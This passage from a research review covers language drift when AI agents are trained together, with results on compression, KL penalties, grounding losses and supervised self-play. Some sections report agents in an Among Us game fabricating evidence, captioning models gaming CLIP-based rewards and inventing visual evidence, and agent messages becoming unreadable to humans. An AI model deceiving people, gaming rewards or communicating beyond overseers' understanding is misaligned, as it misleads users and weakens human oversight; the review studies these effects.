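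Zhu and colleagues also found that models from different companies could usually understand each other's BabelTele the first time they saw it. On a set of reading questions, Claude kept 99.5% of its usual accuracy with text compressed by GPT-5.4, but only about 81% with text from Kimi. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 worked on a task together, they used 44% fewer tokens and kept 99.7% of their usual score.

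So a text can be unreadable to people without being private to one pair of agents. Tests like Denamganaï's, which give a sender's descriptions to an unfamiliar receiver, can detect co-adaptation, but a message in BabelTele might well pass them.

### Private expressions that nobody rewarded

Agents can also develop private expressions without any reward for brevity. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world for studying agents over weeks instead of in short tests. The agents hold roles, vote, earn and spend a currency, and keep memories. Emergence, the company behind the platform, later used it to follow eight populations of ten agents each, and the agents began to use expressions that outsiders could not follow.

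Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. In one world, "cold hands" became a common name for independent reviewers. Agents elsewhere used "the ledger remembers" to warn that their actions could later be held against them. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), agents used that phrase more than five thousand times. Like the GlossoGen agents, they adapted through conversation and memory, but they didn't have the time pressure of a dying patient.

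Baronchelli, who has studied such conventions for twenty years, finds this unsurprising. In a 2015 experiment by Baronchelli and Damon Centola, pairs of people named the same face and earned a reward when they chose the same name. In groups where anyone could meet anyone, repeated meetings were enough for one name to spread until everybody used it. Any name would have earned the same reward, just as any relabelling does.

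Fernández de Lis (2026) reports in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* that up to half of the agents' messages in some worlds were indecipherable after 16 days. Baronchelli notes that there is no evidence of deliberate concealment, which the article's title implies, or of an entirely new language. Some messages were compressed, while others relied on shared metaphors or on technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything.

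"The ledger remembers" is a grammatical English sentence of three words, so it would pass any reasonable length limit and score well on a measure of fluency. It is closest to pragmatic drift, because the agents read a specific warning into words that a person would take as a vague remark about bookkeeping.

The contrast with the studies of brevity is imperfect. Baronchelli suggests that shared expressions are useful partly because they save agents from explaining everything again, so agents may favour short messages even when nothing rewards brevity. Emergence also ran each world only once, so a second run might produce different expressions or far fewer.

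## Rewarding messages that resemble human text

A length cap has no say in which words the sender uses. To influence the words themselves, Lee and colleagues kept the cap and added a second term to the sender's reward:

R = log p(correct German | English message) + β · log p_LM(English message)

The first term is the usual task reward. In the second, p_LM is the probability of the message under a separate language model pretrained on human English. The weight β sets how much task reward the sender gives up for more ordinary English.

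A language model assigns a probability to each word in a sentence, and the logarithm turns the product of those probabilities into a sum. Each word therefore lowers the reward, and unlikely words lower it more. Suppose "child" is a hundred times as probable as "punk" at some point in a caption. Writing "punk" instead carried no penalty under the cap alone, but now it lowers the reward by β × ln 100, or about 4.6β. Training will therefore favour "punk" only if it improves the German enough to raise the reward by more than that.

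The sender received this score once per message. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the score after every word, which worked worse. They suspect that the frequent language scores outweighed the task reward, which comes only at the end.

### Results with four language models

Lee and colleagues trained one language model on Wikipedia articles (the WikiText-103 dataset), two on photo captions (MS COCO and Flickr30k), and one on all three datasets together. Each result below is an average over three runs.

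| Language model in the reward | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| None | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| MS COCO captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 | 27.60 |
| All three | 23.60 | 27.67 |

Even the Wikipedia model prevented over 60% of the loss in English BLEU, and the MS COCO model prevented about 86%. The German improved too.

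The kind of text seems to matter more than the amount. The combined model had the most training text, but it did worse than either caption model. That difference could be noise, since the standard deviations across runs were 1.0 to 1.4 points. The gap of more than three points between the Wikipedia and caption models is less likely to be noise. Multi30k takes its photographs from Flickr30k, so the Flickr30k model may have trained on some of the reference sentences, but it did no better than the MS COCO model.

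Some of the advantage of captions may come from teaching style rather than preventing drift. The sender learned English from TED talks, but BLEU compares its messages with captions. Rewarding the sender for sounding like a caption teaches it the right style, which raises BLEU whether or not the reward stops words from changing meaning.

The reward had a smaller effect in the replication with recurrent agents, where there was less drift to prevent. In *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* (2022), Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues used a language model trained on the English of the TED talks and gave its reward a weight of 0.01. English BLEU was 32.6 before joint training and ended at 30.0 without the reward and 31.5 with it. German BLEU hardly changed.

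### Fluent messages with the wrong content

The language model scores a message without access to the French caption or the photograph. It would therefore give a high score to "democracy is a political system" as a message about two elephants and a lion, and a receiver could learn that the sentence refers to those animals.

The relabelling argument still applies, but to whole sentences rather than single words, because swapping single words usually makes a sentence less probable and so lowers the new reward. Let σ be a rule that exchanges whole sentences of equal probability under the language model. If the sender applies σ and the receiver reverses it, the German and log p_LM stay the same, so neither term of the reward changes.

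A code that scrambled whole sentences would be very hard to learn, and nobody reports one in the translation game. But some smaller changes of meaning barely affect the language model's score. For example, "red" and "blue" are about equally likely in many captions, so the language model does little to prevent a sender from confusing them.

Lee and colleagues measured which kinds of words the sender recovered. For each word in the human English text of the TED-talk development set, they checked whether the sender produced it.

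| Kind of word in the human English | No language model | With language model |
|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% |
| Full stop | 36% | 84% |
| Determiners such as "the" | 57% | 72% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the words that hold a sentence together. Nouns and verbs barely moved, and adjectives got worse.

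The old man in the black jacket shows the same pattern. With the language model in the reward, the sender wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by a full stop and quotation marks. This is far more readable than the earlier version with "teaching" and the repeated "table", but it drops the jacket's colour, and so does the receiver's German. For an American football player in red and white, the sender wrote "a player of white and red talking to a coach", and the receiver's German describes a soccer player dressed in white. The sender's message doesn't name the sport and the receiver chose the wrong one, so this looks more like a guess than a private code.

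Even with the language model in place, Lee and colleagues also saw words take on new meanings, as in the "punk" problem, though less often.

The reward itself caused the excess quotation marks. They are common in language-model training text but rare in Multi30k, and the sender used far too many of them. It also overused other frequent tokens. Its vocabulary on the Multi30k development set shrank from 2,867 distinct tokens to 2,438, whereas it had grown without the language model. A plain likelihood reward encourages this because it is highest for the single most probable sentence, and people do not write the most probable sentence every time. Each token lowers the reward, which should shorten messages, but predictable padding lowers it very little. Lee's token counts imply that messages still averaged about 14 tokens, the same as without the language model.

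### The KL penalty and its two directions

Most current work on language models uses a relative of this reward, a penalty on the KL divergence between the model in training and a fixed reference model. Noukhovitch and colleagues give the standard form in their 2023 paper:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the input, y is the text, r is the ordinary reward, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the same model before training. The penalty on a single text is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under π and its probability under π₀. The average of this logarithm over the texts that the model writes is the KL divergence of π from π₀.

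KL divergence is not symmetric, and the two directions lead to different training methods. Lu and colleagues worked this out for language drift. Let P be the agent's distribution over messages and Q the reference model's. In the first direction,

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log P − log Q] = −H(P) − E_P[log Q]

where E_P is an average over messages that the agent writes and H(P) is the entropy of P, a measure of how varied its messages are. Minimising this divergence means maximising H(P) + E_P[log Q]. The second part is Lee's language-model reward. The first is a bonus for variety.

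In the other direction,

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log Q] − E_Q[log P]

The agent cannot affect the first part, so minimising the divergence means maximising E_Q[log P], the average log-probability the agent gives to samples from Q. This is ordinary supervised training on text from Q, and if Q is a stock of human-written examples, it is the supervised half of S2P.

A small case shows how the directions differ. Suppose people describe a picture as "a dog runs" half of the time and "a dog is running" the other half. A sender that always writes "a dog runs" has a KL(P‖Q) of only ln 2, about 0.69, but its KL(Q‖P) is infinite, because it never produces a sentence that people use. Another sender divides its messages equally between the two good sentences and "dog dog runs". Its KL(P‖Q) is infinite, because people never write the third sentence, while its KL(Q‖P) is ln 1.5, about 0.41. (Real language models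 give every sentence some probability, so the infinities become large numbers.)

The usual penalty, KL(P‖Q), is therefore large when the model produces garbage but fairly small when it stops using some ordinary ways of speaking. Sullivan and Koller define language drift by the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from human language to the model, so a model can keep the usual penalty low and still drift a good deal by their measure.

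### When the penalty made drift worse

Lu and colleagues tested KL(P‖Q) in the translation game, with a language model trained on MS COCO captions as Q and a weight of 0.1. The agents scored worse in both German and English than agents trained jointly with no constraint, and other weights did not help. When Lu and colleagues removed the entropy term, leaving only the reward for probable English, the agents did better than the unconstrained pair on both scores. These agents still drifted more than those trained with Lu's own method.

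Lu and colleagues blame the entropy term, which encourages exploration. This is plausible, since the term rewards the sender for varying its message for the same French caption, which makes the signal less reliable for the receiver and gives odd wordings more chances to catch on. A higher temperature also led to lower language scores in the Lewis game. But Lee's sender also had a separately weighted bonus for varied output, and the language-model reward still helped it a great deal. Variety may do harm only when the bonus is too strong, or only with the Gumbel estimator.

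There is a further problem with this choice of Q, which removing the entropy term doesn't cure. The caption model does not read the French. Averaged over French captions o, the penalty on messages m splits exactly into two parts:

average of KL(P(m|o)‖Q(m)) = I(o; m) + KL(P(m)‖Q(m))

P(m) is how often the sender writes m overall, and I(o; m) is mutual information, which measures how much a message reveals about the caption. The penalty therefore discourages informative messages, and it can reach zero only if the sender ignores the French. The plain likelihood reward has a cruder version of this weakness, since it is highest when the sender writes the same very common caption every time. The task reward prevents that extreme, but the missing adjectives in Lee's runs are what one would expect from a milder version of the same effect.

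The standard formula avoids this because π₀ receives the same input as the model being trained. A pretrained translator would give "democracy is a political system" a tiny probability as a translation of a caption about elephants, so the penalty helps preserve some of the meaning as well as the grammar. It also helps preserve the pretrained sender's mistakes. For a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall, Lu's pretrained sender produced "a man named after a rock man", and a penalty towards that sender would discourage the correct translation.

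In their 2023 version of the translation game, which used transformers, Noukhovitch and colleagues used an English-only language model for the KL penalty. English BLEU was 30.8 with the penalty and 29.6 without it, and German BLEU was 33.2 either way. A sender that they did not train in the game scored 36.3 in English, so the penalty recovered less than a fifth of the drop in English BLEU.

They had more success with references that contain no human text of their own. In the 2022 study, Noukhovitch and colleagues penalised the sender's divergence from a running average of its own recent weights. After each update they set

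average ← η · average + (1 − η) · current weights

with η a constant. English BLEU stayed at 32.6, where it had started, and the German reached 29.8, half a point below the unconstrained pair. Their interpretation is that drift comes largely from noisy training, which a slow-moving reference smooths out.

A running average of the sender can drift away from English over the long term because it follows the sender. In the 2023 paper, Noukhovitch and colleagues expected this to happen slowly, so they added resets. Every 23,000 steps, they replaced the sender with its running average and returned the average to the original pretrained weights. With two resets and a very weak KL penalty, the agents scored 32.9 in German and 36.3 in English, and their English was as good as the untrained sender's.

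### A readability reward for language-model agents

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, put a naturalness constraint and a length cost into the same reward. They trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to play both agents in a conversation. In some tasks, each agent held half of the information needed to answer a question. In others, one agent proposed a solution and its partner criticised it. The reward for a whole conversation was

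R = R_task − λ_token · R_token + λ_loss · (1 / R_loss)

R_task is the quality of the final answer, and R_token is the conversation's length as a fraction of the longest one sampled for the same question. For R_loss, Chen and colleagues computed how improbable each turn was under the original Llama model and used the value for the least probable turn. A single garbled message therefore gives the whole conversation a bad R_loss, even if the other messages are fluent.

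Using the inverse of the loss makes this constraint gentler than Lee's. A loss of 2 gives a reward of 0.5, a loss of 4 gives 0.25, and complete gibberish gives almost nothing. At most, an agent misses the bonus that a normal message would have brought, whereas Lee's reward falls without limit as a message becomes less probable.

Chen and colleagues used the reward to select training material. They sampled many conversations, ranked them, and trained the model on the best ones (supervised training), on pairs of better and worse turns (preference training), or by alternating between the two methods. They then repeated the experiment without the readability term. The results below are for 2WikiMultiHopQA, where an answer requires facts from both agents. F1 measures the overlap between the agents' answer and the correct one.

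| Training | F1 with the term | F1 without | Tokens with the term | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 72.4 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 45.4 |
| Preference | 66.1 | 63.0 | 35.9 | 54.6 |
| Alternating | 74.2 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 38.1 |

The answers got worse in every case, by 0.1 to 1.5 points on a set of school science questions. Messages mostly became shorter, as expected when nothing offsets the length penalty, but they became longer under preference training on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

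In one example, the agents had to say which of two films was more recent. Without the readability term, the first agent sent only "1968" and an answer, without saying which film the year belonged to. With the term, it sent a short, easy-to-follow list that paired "Film" with the title and "Release" with the year.

It isn't ordinary English, though, and Chen and colleagues did not ask for that. They told the agents in the prompt that "Natural language is suitable for human, but not for you". Before the main training, they had also fine-tuned the model on conversations in formats such as lists and JSON, a notation for structured data. The original Llama model can assign such text a high probability, especially if it is given the same instructions. Chen and colleagues call the term a proxy for readability, and the examples partly support this, but the term measures how predictable a message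 is to Llama. They did not test whether people understood the messages.

### Length costs, lies and fooled detectors

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) isolates the effect of a length penalty on grammar. The researchers trained a model on tasks where the word "that" was optional, as in "she said (that) it rained", and penalized it for length. The model had no partner to adapt to. Without a KL penalty, it omitted "that" more than 98% of the time at every level of the length penalty, whereas people include or omit it depending on context.

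Each of those sentences is good English, so a likelihood reward would penalise them little. If people used "that" half of the time, the two forms would be equally probable and the reward would not favour either. A full KL penalty does discourage always using the same form, because it includes the entropy term that caused so many problems in Lu's experiment. Always choosing one of two equally common forms adds ln 2 to the penalty each time. That amount is limited, so a large enough length penalty would outweigh it.

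Sarkar and colleagues report that the Among Us players' English collapsed when the KL penalty was too weak. Special action tokens, which the players produced to choose moves, also began to appear in their discussions because training made those tokens more probable everywhere. The best remedy was to require the model to keep predicting what it would observe next in the game.

The final players spoke in recognisable sentences, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)", but the crewmates often made up evidence. Training rewarded them for raising the others' belief that the real killer was guilty, and the false evidence achieved this. Such lies are not language drift, since the words keep their meanings. But a false sighting is as probable under a language model as a true one, so anyone who trusted these discussions because they were fluent would be misled.

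Few researchers have trained the messages of language-model teams directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists only three reinforcement-learning methods that directly address how agents communicate. It also describes a system in which agents exchange internal vectors instead of words, so there is no text for a naturalness constraint to score.

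*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) comes closer to the setting of the translation game. One model plays every member of a team, and training rewards the parts of a message that share useful information or ask for it. The researchers add a penalty for diverging from a reference model and train on the original model's answers to general prompts, which amounts to using both directions of the KL divergence. However, they say this is to preserve general abilities, and the training on the original model's answers does not cover the team's discussions.

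Any reward of this kind also depends on the program that computes it. Developers of reasoning models sometimes reward a response for staying in one language, as DeepSeek did with R1. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model called M-Thinker that answered a Thai mathematics question correctly but kept switching between English and Chinese, sometimes from one token to the next. A language detector rated the response as Thai with a score of 0.9999995.

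## Grounding losses that tie messages to images and tasks

A grounding loss uses a model that, unlike the language model, receives what the message is about, such as a photograph, and scores how well the message fits it. This model's weights stay fixed during joint training, so its score will still depend on the old meaning of "punk" even if the sender and receiver settle on a new one.

### An image ranker in the sender's reward

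Neither agent in the translation game has access to the photographs that the captions describe. Lee and colleagues used them to add a term to the sender's reward:

R = log p(correct German | English message) + β_G · log p_G(image | English message)

Here p_G is the probability, given only the message, that a separately trained image ranker assigns to the right photograph, and β_G is the weight of the term. Most of the grounded runs also included the language-model term.

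The ranker is of a type called VSE++. One network turns a sentence into 512 numbers, another does the same for a photograph, and the score s measures how close the two sets of numbers are. Training on human captions from Flickr30k places each photograph near its own captions and away from those of other photographs. The usual way to turn such scores into a probability is to compare photographs:

p_G(v | m) = exp(s(v, m)) / Σ exp(s(v′, m))

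where m is the message, v is the right photograph and the sum runs over all candidates v′. A message then has to fit its own photograph better than it fits the others. "A man" is true of a great many photographs, so it would earn little.

### Why a relabelled code now loses reward

The receiver can learn to reverse a relabelling π, but the ranker can't, so p_G(v | π(m)) will usually be lower than p_G(v | m).

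Suppose the ranker gives the photograph of the child on the rock a probability of 0.8 after "a child sitting on a rock" and 0.1 after "a punk sitting on a rock". Writing "punk" then lowers the reward by β_G × ln 8, or about 2.1β_G, even if the German translation is perfect. If the colour of a jacket helps to identify the photograph, the ranker's score should also drop when the sender calls a red jacket blue, an error that the language model hardly penalises.

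The average of the grounding term splits into three parts:

average of log p_G(v | m) = I(v; m) − H(v) − average of KL(p(v | m) ‖ p_G(v | m))

I(v; m) is the mutual information between photographs and messages, and H(v) is the entropy of the photographs, which the sender can't affect. In the last term, p(v | m) is the true probability of each photograph given the message, based on how this sender uses words. A relabelled code carries exactly as much information about the photographs as English does, so I(v; m) stays the same. But the last term grows, because the ranker scores the message as a human caption and ranks the wrong photographs too high.

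The language-model reward pushes the sender towards common captions that reveal little about the image, while the grounding term rewards it for revealing more. One would therefore expect the two terms to work better together than either does alone.

The grounding term still leaves the sender some freedom in its wording. If the ranker can find the photograph just as easily from "child rock sitting", the term does not train the sender to write a sentence.

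### What grounding added in the translation game

Lee and colleagues ran each combination three times and averaged the scores. Before joint training, English BLEU was 27.18 and German BLEU was 16.30.

| Language model in the reward | English, no grounding | English, with grounding | German, no grounding | German, with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 | 14.20 | 24.51 | 26.23 |
| Wikipedia | 21.63 | 23.65 | 26.88 | 27.87 |
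| MS COCO captions | 25.05 | 26.24 | 27.66 | 27.86 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 | 25.99 | 27.60 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 24.75 | 27.67 | 28.08 |

Grounding alone barely improved the English. It recovered 1.8 of the 14.8 BLEU points lost, with a standard deviation of 1.6 across the grounded runs. Lee and colleagues attribute this to BLEU, which depends primarily on the surface form of a text. They are probably right, but this also means the messages were still far from English sentences.

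Adding grounding on top of a language model raised English BLEU by 1.1 to 2.0 points. The best English score, 26.24, is less than a point below the pretrained sender's. The best German score, 28.08, came from the combined language model with grounding, still below the 30.73 of a direct French-to-German translator.

The gain was largest with the Wikipedia model, which had learned the least about captions. The ranker learned from captions, so it may have raised BLEU partly by encouraging caption style, whether or not it kept words from changing their meaning. Caption style can't easily explain the gain with the combined model, which had also trained on Flickr30k captions.

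To check the gains, Lee and colleagues ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems sentence by sentence, on many resampled versions of the test set. The grounded English differed significantly from the ungrounded English with every language model (p < 0.02). For each setting, though, the sentences came from only one of three trained models, the one with the median German score. The test therefore shows that two particular models differ across the test set, but not whether three new runs would come out in the same order. The standard deviations across the grounded runs with a language model range from 0.3 to 1.9 points, so some are as large as the gains. Better evidence for the effect is that English and German both improved in all five rows of the table.

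All these runs also had the length cap, so we can't separate its effect from that of grounding. Grounding may reduce padding even without the cap. With a language model but no grounding, messages averaged about 14 tokens on the Multi30k development set, and 22% of the tokens repeated an earlier one in the same message. With grounding added, the figures were about 12.7 tokens and 16%. It is unknown whether the ranker would still limit padding if the sender could use 40 tokens.

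### The words that came back

The language-model reward had mostly restored function words such as "to" and "the". Lee and colleagues added grounding and counted the recovered words again.

| Kind of word in the human English | With language model | With language model and grounding |
|---|---|---|
| "to" | 55% | 62% |
| Full stop | 84% | 88% |
| Determiners such as "the" | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 39% | 43% |
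| Verbs | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 25% | 29% |

Adjectives improved most, by 12 points, but only back to their level with neither constraint (32%). The gain for verbs is clearer, since the language model alone had left them almost unchanged.

These counts come from the TED-talk data, which has no photographs. The ranker never scored a message about a TED talk, so the sender must have carried over something it learned from captions. Lee and colleagues give no such counts for the pretrained sender, so it's hard to say how much of its original vocabulary the sender kept. Recall for nouns is only 43%, partly because the count treats every synonym as a miss.

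The message about the old man, "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table", mentions the jacket's colour again, and the receiver's German also has a black jacket. For the American football player, the sender wrote "a football player in white and red talking to a coach", which restores the sport and both colours, but the receiver still described him as a soccer player. The word "American" is in the French but missing from both the message and the human English caption, so a message written by a human could have led to the same mistake.

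The learning curves also show that English from the agents with only the language-model reward was slightly more probable as human text than the grounded agents' English, but matched the human captions less well.

Lee and colleagues saw no reassigned words like "punk" in the runs that combined grounding with a language model. That is encouraging, but they don't say how many messages they checked, so they could easily have missed a rarer reassignment.

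### What an image ranker cannot check

The formula requires a picture for every message during joint training, which is its most obvious limit. The sender can work without pictures after training, but the training material has to be something people can photograph, which rules out an offer in a negotiation or an accusation in Among Us.

The ranker's score can only reflect what is visible in the photograph. Words like "yesterday" or "because" will rarely help to find a picture, so a sender could misuse them without lowering the score much. This is an inference from how the ranker works, since Lee and colleagues didn't test grounding on messages about things a picture can't show. A message can also be true of the picture and still carry a private meaning, as "Mike has a hat" did for Lazaridou and colleagues. Preventing that kind of drift requires a constraint on the partner.

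A subtler risk is that the sender learns to raise the ranker's score instead of describing the picture. The best evidence comes from single models that write captions. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trained a model on human captions and then rewarded it with the score of CLIP, a large model that rates how well a text fits an image. BLEU fell from 32.5 to 6.2, but the share of captions from which a CLIP model could retrieve the right image rose from 21.8% to 42.5%, compared with 29.5% for human captions.

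Some of the fall in BLEU is harmless, because the new captions included details that people had left out. But one caption of an airport ended with the garbled phrase "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The researchers then trained CLIP's text network to recognise captions with repeated, removed or shuffled words, and added a grammar score to the reward. BLEU recovered to 16.9, with retrieval at 35.8%. Human judges preferred these captions to those of the model trained only on human captions, by 49% to 42%.

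This fits the result in the translation game, where grounding did little without a language model. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also pairs an image score with a text likelihood, and notes that incoherent text may still earn a high reward. It adds that language models tend to overrate repetitive phrases, so the likelihood score won't catch every failure the image score misses. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) again found repeated words and broken grammar under CLIP-based rewards.

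Newer captioning models have some of the same problems. *CCCaption* (2026) lists wordy descriptions and severe hallucinations among the side effects of reinforcement learning. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that earned a high reward by answering a chart question correctly while making up the visual evidence for its answer.

None of these models had a partner learning alongside it, so it is only an inference that agents in the translation game would exploit the ranker too. The task reward might discourage this, since strings like "motion position area" don't help with the German translation, and the length cap leaves little room for them. Lee and colleagues print no messages from the run with grounding alone, which would be the first place to look for such strings. Even so, once a ranker is part of the reward, image retrieval by a similar ranker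 is no longer an independent measure of semantic drift.

### Many tasks with one receiver

Tasks can provide grounding in a looser sense. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, trained several senders, each with its own task, to instruct one shared receiver. If "build a spearman" has to work in several games, it is harder for a sender and the receiver to establish a private meaning that helps in only one.

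They proved a version of this for a tiny game. The sender sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the receiver presses a button. Red is right for the triangle and blue for the square. Let x be the probability that the sender names the right button, and y the probability that the receiver presses the button named. The pair succeeds with probability

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

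This equals 1 if x and y are both 1, which is English, or both 0, which is English with the colours swapped. Training moves x in proportion to 2y − 1 and y in proportion to 2x − 1. If the receiver mostly understands English, with y = 0.7, but the sender is poor, with x = 0.2, the sender improves at a rate of 0.4 while the receiver gets worse at a rate of 0.6. The pair ends up with the swapped code whenever x + y starts below 1, as it does here, so a receiver that began with decent English can lose it because of its partner's mistakes.

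A second task reverses the buttons and has its own sender, which starts with the same habits as the first. The first sender says "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square with probability x₁, and the second does so with probability x₂. The receiver's y now moves in proportion to x₁ − x₂, which is zero at the start because the senders start alike. Meanwhile, the senders adjust to the receiver. Since the receiver leans towards English, x₁ rises and x₂ falls, which makes y rise too. Jacob and colleagues proved that if the two senders start alike, a receiver that starts above y = ½ never drifts in this game, however bad the senders are.

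The swapped code would still earn full reward on both tasks if all three agents used it. Extra tasks therefore change which of the equally rewarded codes the agents arrive at, but unlike a fixed ranker, they don't break the tie between English and its relabellings. The proof also assumes two exactly opposite tasks and agents with one adjustable parameter each, and Jacob and colleagues leave more general games to later work.

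Their larger experiment used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies of swordsmen, spearmen, cavalry, archers and dragons. The agents first learned from 5,392 games in which one person gave written instructions and another carried them out. Joint training then rewarded them for winning. The sender could only choose among the 500 most common human instructions, which prevented structural drift, but the meanings of the instructions could still change. The researchers created new tasks by changing how effective each unit was against the others.

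With the original rules, a pair trained on that game alone won 65.7% of its games, and the multitask receiver, trained on three variants, won 76.5% with its own sender. To test for drift, Jacob and colleagues replaced the sender with one that had learned only from the human games. The win rates fell to 48.4% and 60.7%. The multitask receiver also did better than the single-task receiver with senders from three other variants of the game, by 14 to 15 points each time.

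However, the multitask receiver was stronger to begin with. Changing to the human-trained sender lowered the single-task pair's score by 17.3 points and the multitask pair's by 15.8, nearly the same amount. After three times as much training, the drops grew to 27.7 and 23.4 points. Part of this is surely due to strategy, since the human-trained sender was a weaker player, but continuing drift would also widen the gap.

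A more direct test compared the unit named in an instruction with the unit the receiver built. For each named unit, the researchers measured how often the receiver built something else, then added up these proportions. The total would be 0 if the receiver always built the named unit. It was 2.98 for the single-task receiver and 1.98 for the multitask one, so multitask training reduced the mismatch by about a third.

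"Swordman" shifted more than most words because spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so a receiver that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen won more often. The wrong reading therefore had an advantage over the right one, whereas in the translation game "punk" was only as good as "child".

The test used the human-trained sender in place of people, who never played with the trained agents. It therefore measures whether the receiver still follows instructions as people used them in the original games.

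### Descriptions from a program or a language model

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) tied messages to descriptions of what the agent observes, which a small program generates. In their main game, four agents hunt prey on a grid, and each sees only the squares around it. The program turns an agent's view into a few words that give the direction of any visible prey. While the agents learn to hunt, one loss trains them to produce these descriptions, and another trains them to match descriptions with observations.

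The language-trained agents did better than agents with invented codes on all five tasks. To test for co-adaptation, the researchers also built mixed teams from agents that had trained separately, and the language-trained agents' success fell only moderately. One comparison method sent vectors instead of words, with a loss that pulled the vectors towards a language model's representation of the same descriptions. The success of its mixed teams fell about as much as that of mixed teams with no grounding in language. Bringing the vectors close to the language model's representations was evidently not enough for agents that had not trained together to understand each other, although mixed teams can also fail because their members hunt differently.

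Toquebiau and colleagues inserted messages such as "north" by hand, rather than testing human partners, and found that the agents became more likely to move that way. The effect was weaker for "west", because these agents already tended to go left. The agents' language is also tiny, with an average message of 1.19 tokens. The method requires someone to write a program that can describe everything worth mentioning in a task.

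Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, got their descriptions from large language models, since reinforcement learning needs more examples than people could practically supply. Language-model agents played the task first, and the researchers stored what they said in each situation. A trained agent's message c is a vector, and the grounding loss compares it with the vector c_h of the stored sentence for the same observation and action:

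L = 1 − cos(c, c_h)

The loss is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. To read a message, a person looks up the stored sentence with the most similar vector. A language model wrote that sentence, so it will be fluent whatever the agents use the vector to mean, and its fluency is not evidence against drift.

Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, kept this loss but replaced the vectors with short strings of discrete symbols, which need 32 bits per step instead of 8,192. They also trained agents in the same situation to send similar messages. When they removed the language loss in a hunt where nearly blind agents must find the prey, the average time to finish rose only from 9.1 to 10.9 steps, while the BLEU of the looked-up sentences against the stored ones fell from 65 to 4. The agents could coordinate fairly well with symbols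 unrelated to language, so readability had to come from the loss.

It also depended on how many situations the stored sentences covered. In a larger version of the hunt, BLEU was 70 when every situation had a reference sentence and 30 when only a quarter did.

Both projects tested teams of two trained agents and a language model, which took the place of a person. With a GPT-4 partner, the agents of Du and colleagues needed 18.7 steps on average to finish a bomb-disposal task, and those trained by the method of Li and colleagues needed 23.2. An older method with no grounding in language needed 20.3, so grounding doesn't reliably help even with this kind of partner. The averages cover only 24 games each and vary a lot. A language model may also understand the agents' messages better than a person would, since Gemini could read the compressed BabelTele text better than university students could.

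Some studies have included people. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), the sender played a picture game and also had to learn the conventional names of objects. The researchers then had people take the receiver's place and showed them two pictures with the sender's word. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022), Karten, Tucker and colleagues had people work in teams with trained agents. People learned the agents' symbols faster and better when the symbols came from a learned space of meanings than when they were arbitrary. But those people were learning the agents' code, so the result doesn't show that agents can keep to a language people already know.

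## Continuing to train on human-written examples

A grounding loss needs a picture, a program or a stored sentence for each situation the agents meet. A simpler resource is already at hand when joint training begins: the human-written examples that taught the agents the language in the first place. In supervised self-play (S2P), the agents keep training on those examples while they play the game. Each agent minimises

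L = L_task + α · L_human

L_task falls as the pair gets better at the game. L_human is the cross-entropy on human-written pairs, which for the sender in the translation game is

L_human = −average of log p(human English | French)

over the translated TED talks from pretraining. The weight α sets how much the human examples count. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the receiver also kept training on the English and German versions of the talks.

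If a French talk mentions "un enfant" and the human translation has "a child", L_human rises whenever the sender shifts probability from "child" to "punk", however well the receiver decodes "punk". A language model without access to the French can't supply this correction, and an image ranker can supply it only for things that appear in photographs.

However, the human examples are talks, while the game uses captions. A sender could do well on both losses by translating talks into perfect English and captions into a private code. Using separate codes for common words would be hard to learn, because the same weights handle both kinds of text. Words that are frequent in captions but rare in talks get much less protection against drift.

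### Which should come first

In 2017, Mike Lewis's negotiating agents alternated between supervised training on human examples and self-play. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) later named this mixture supervised self-play (S2P) and compared different schedules for it in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*. They wanted to use as few human examples as possible, so they measured how well a trained receiver did with an expert sender that used the target language.

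One game was a larger version of the Lewis game, with six properties, ten values for each, and an invented language of 60 words. In the other, the receiver had to pick one picture out of ten from an English caption. In both games, the agents did best when they trained on all the human examples before any self-play. This order needed the fewest examples to reach 95% accuracy in the Lewis game, and it gave the highest accuracy for a fixed 10,000 examples in the picture game. Researchers in emergent communication had often planned the reverse, letting agents invent a language and translating it into a human one later.

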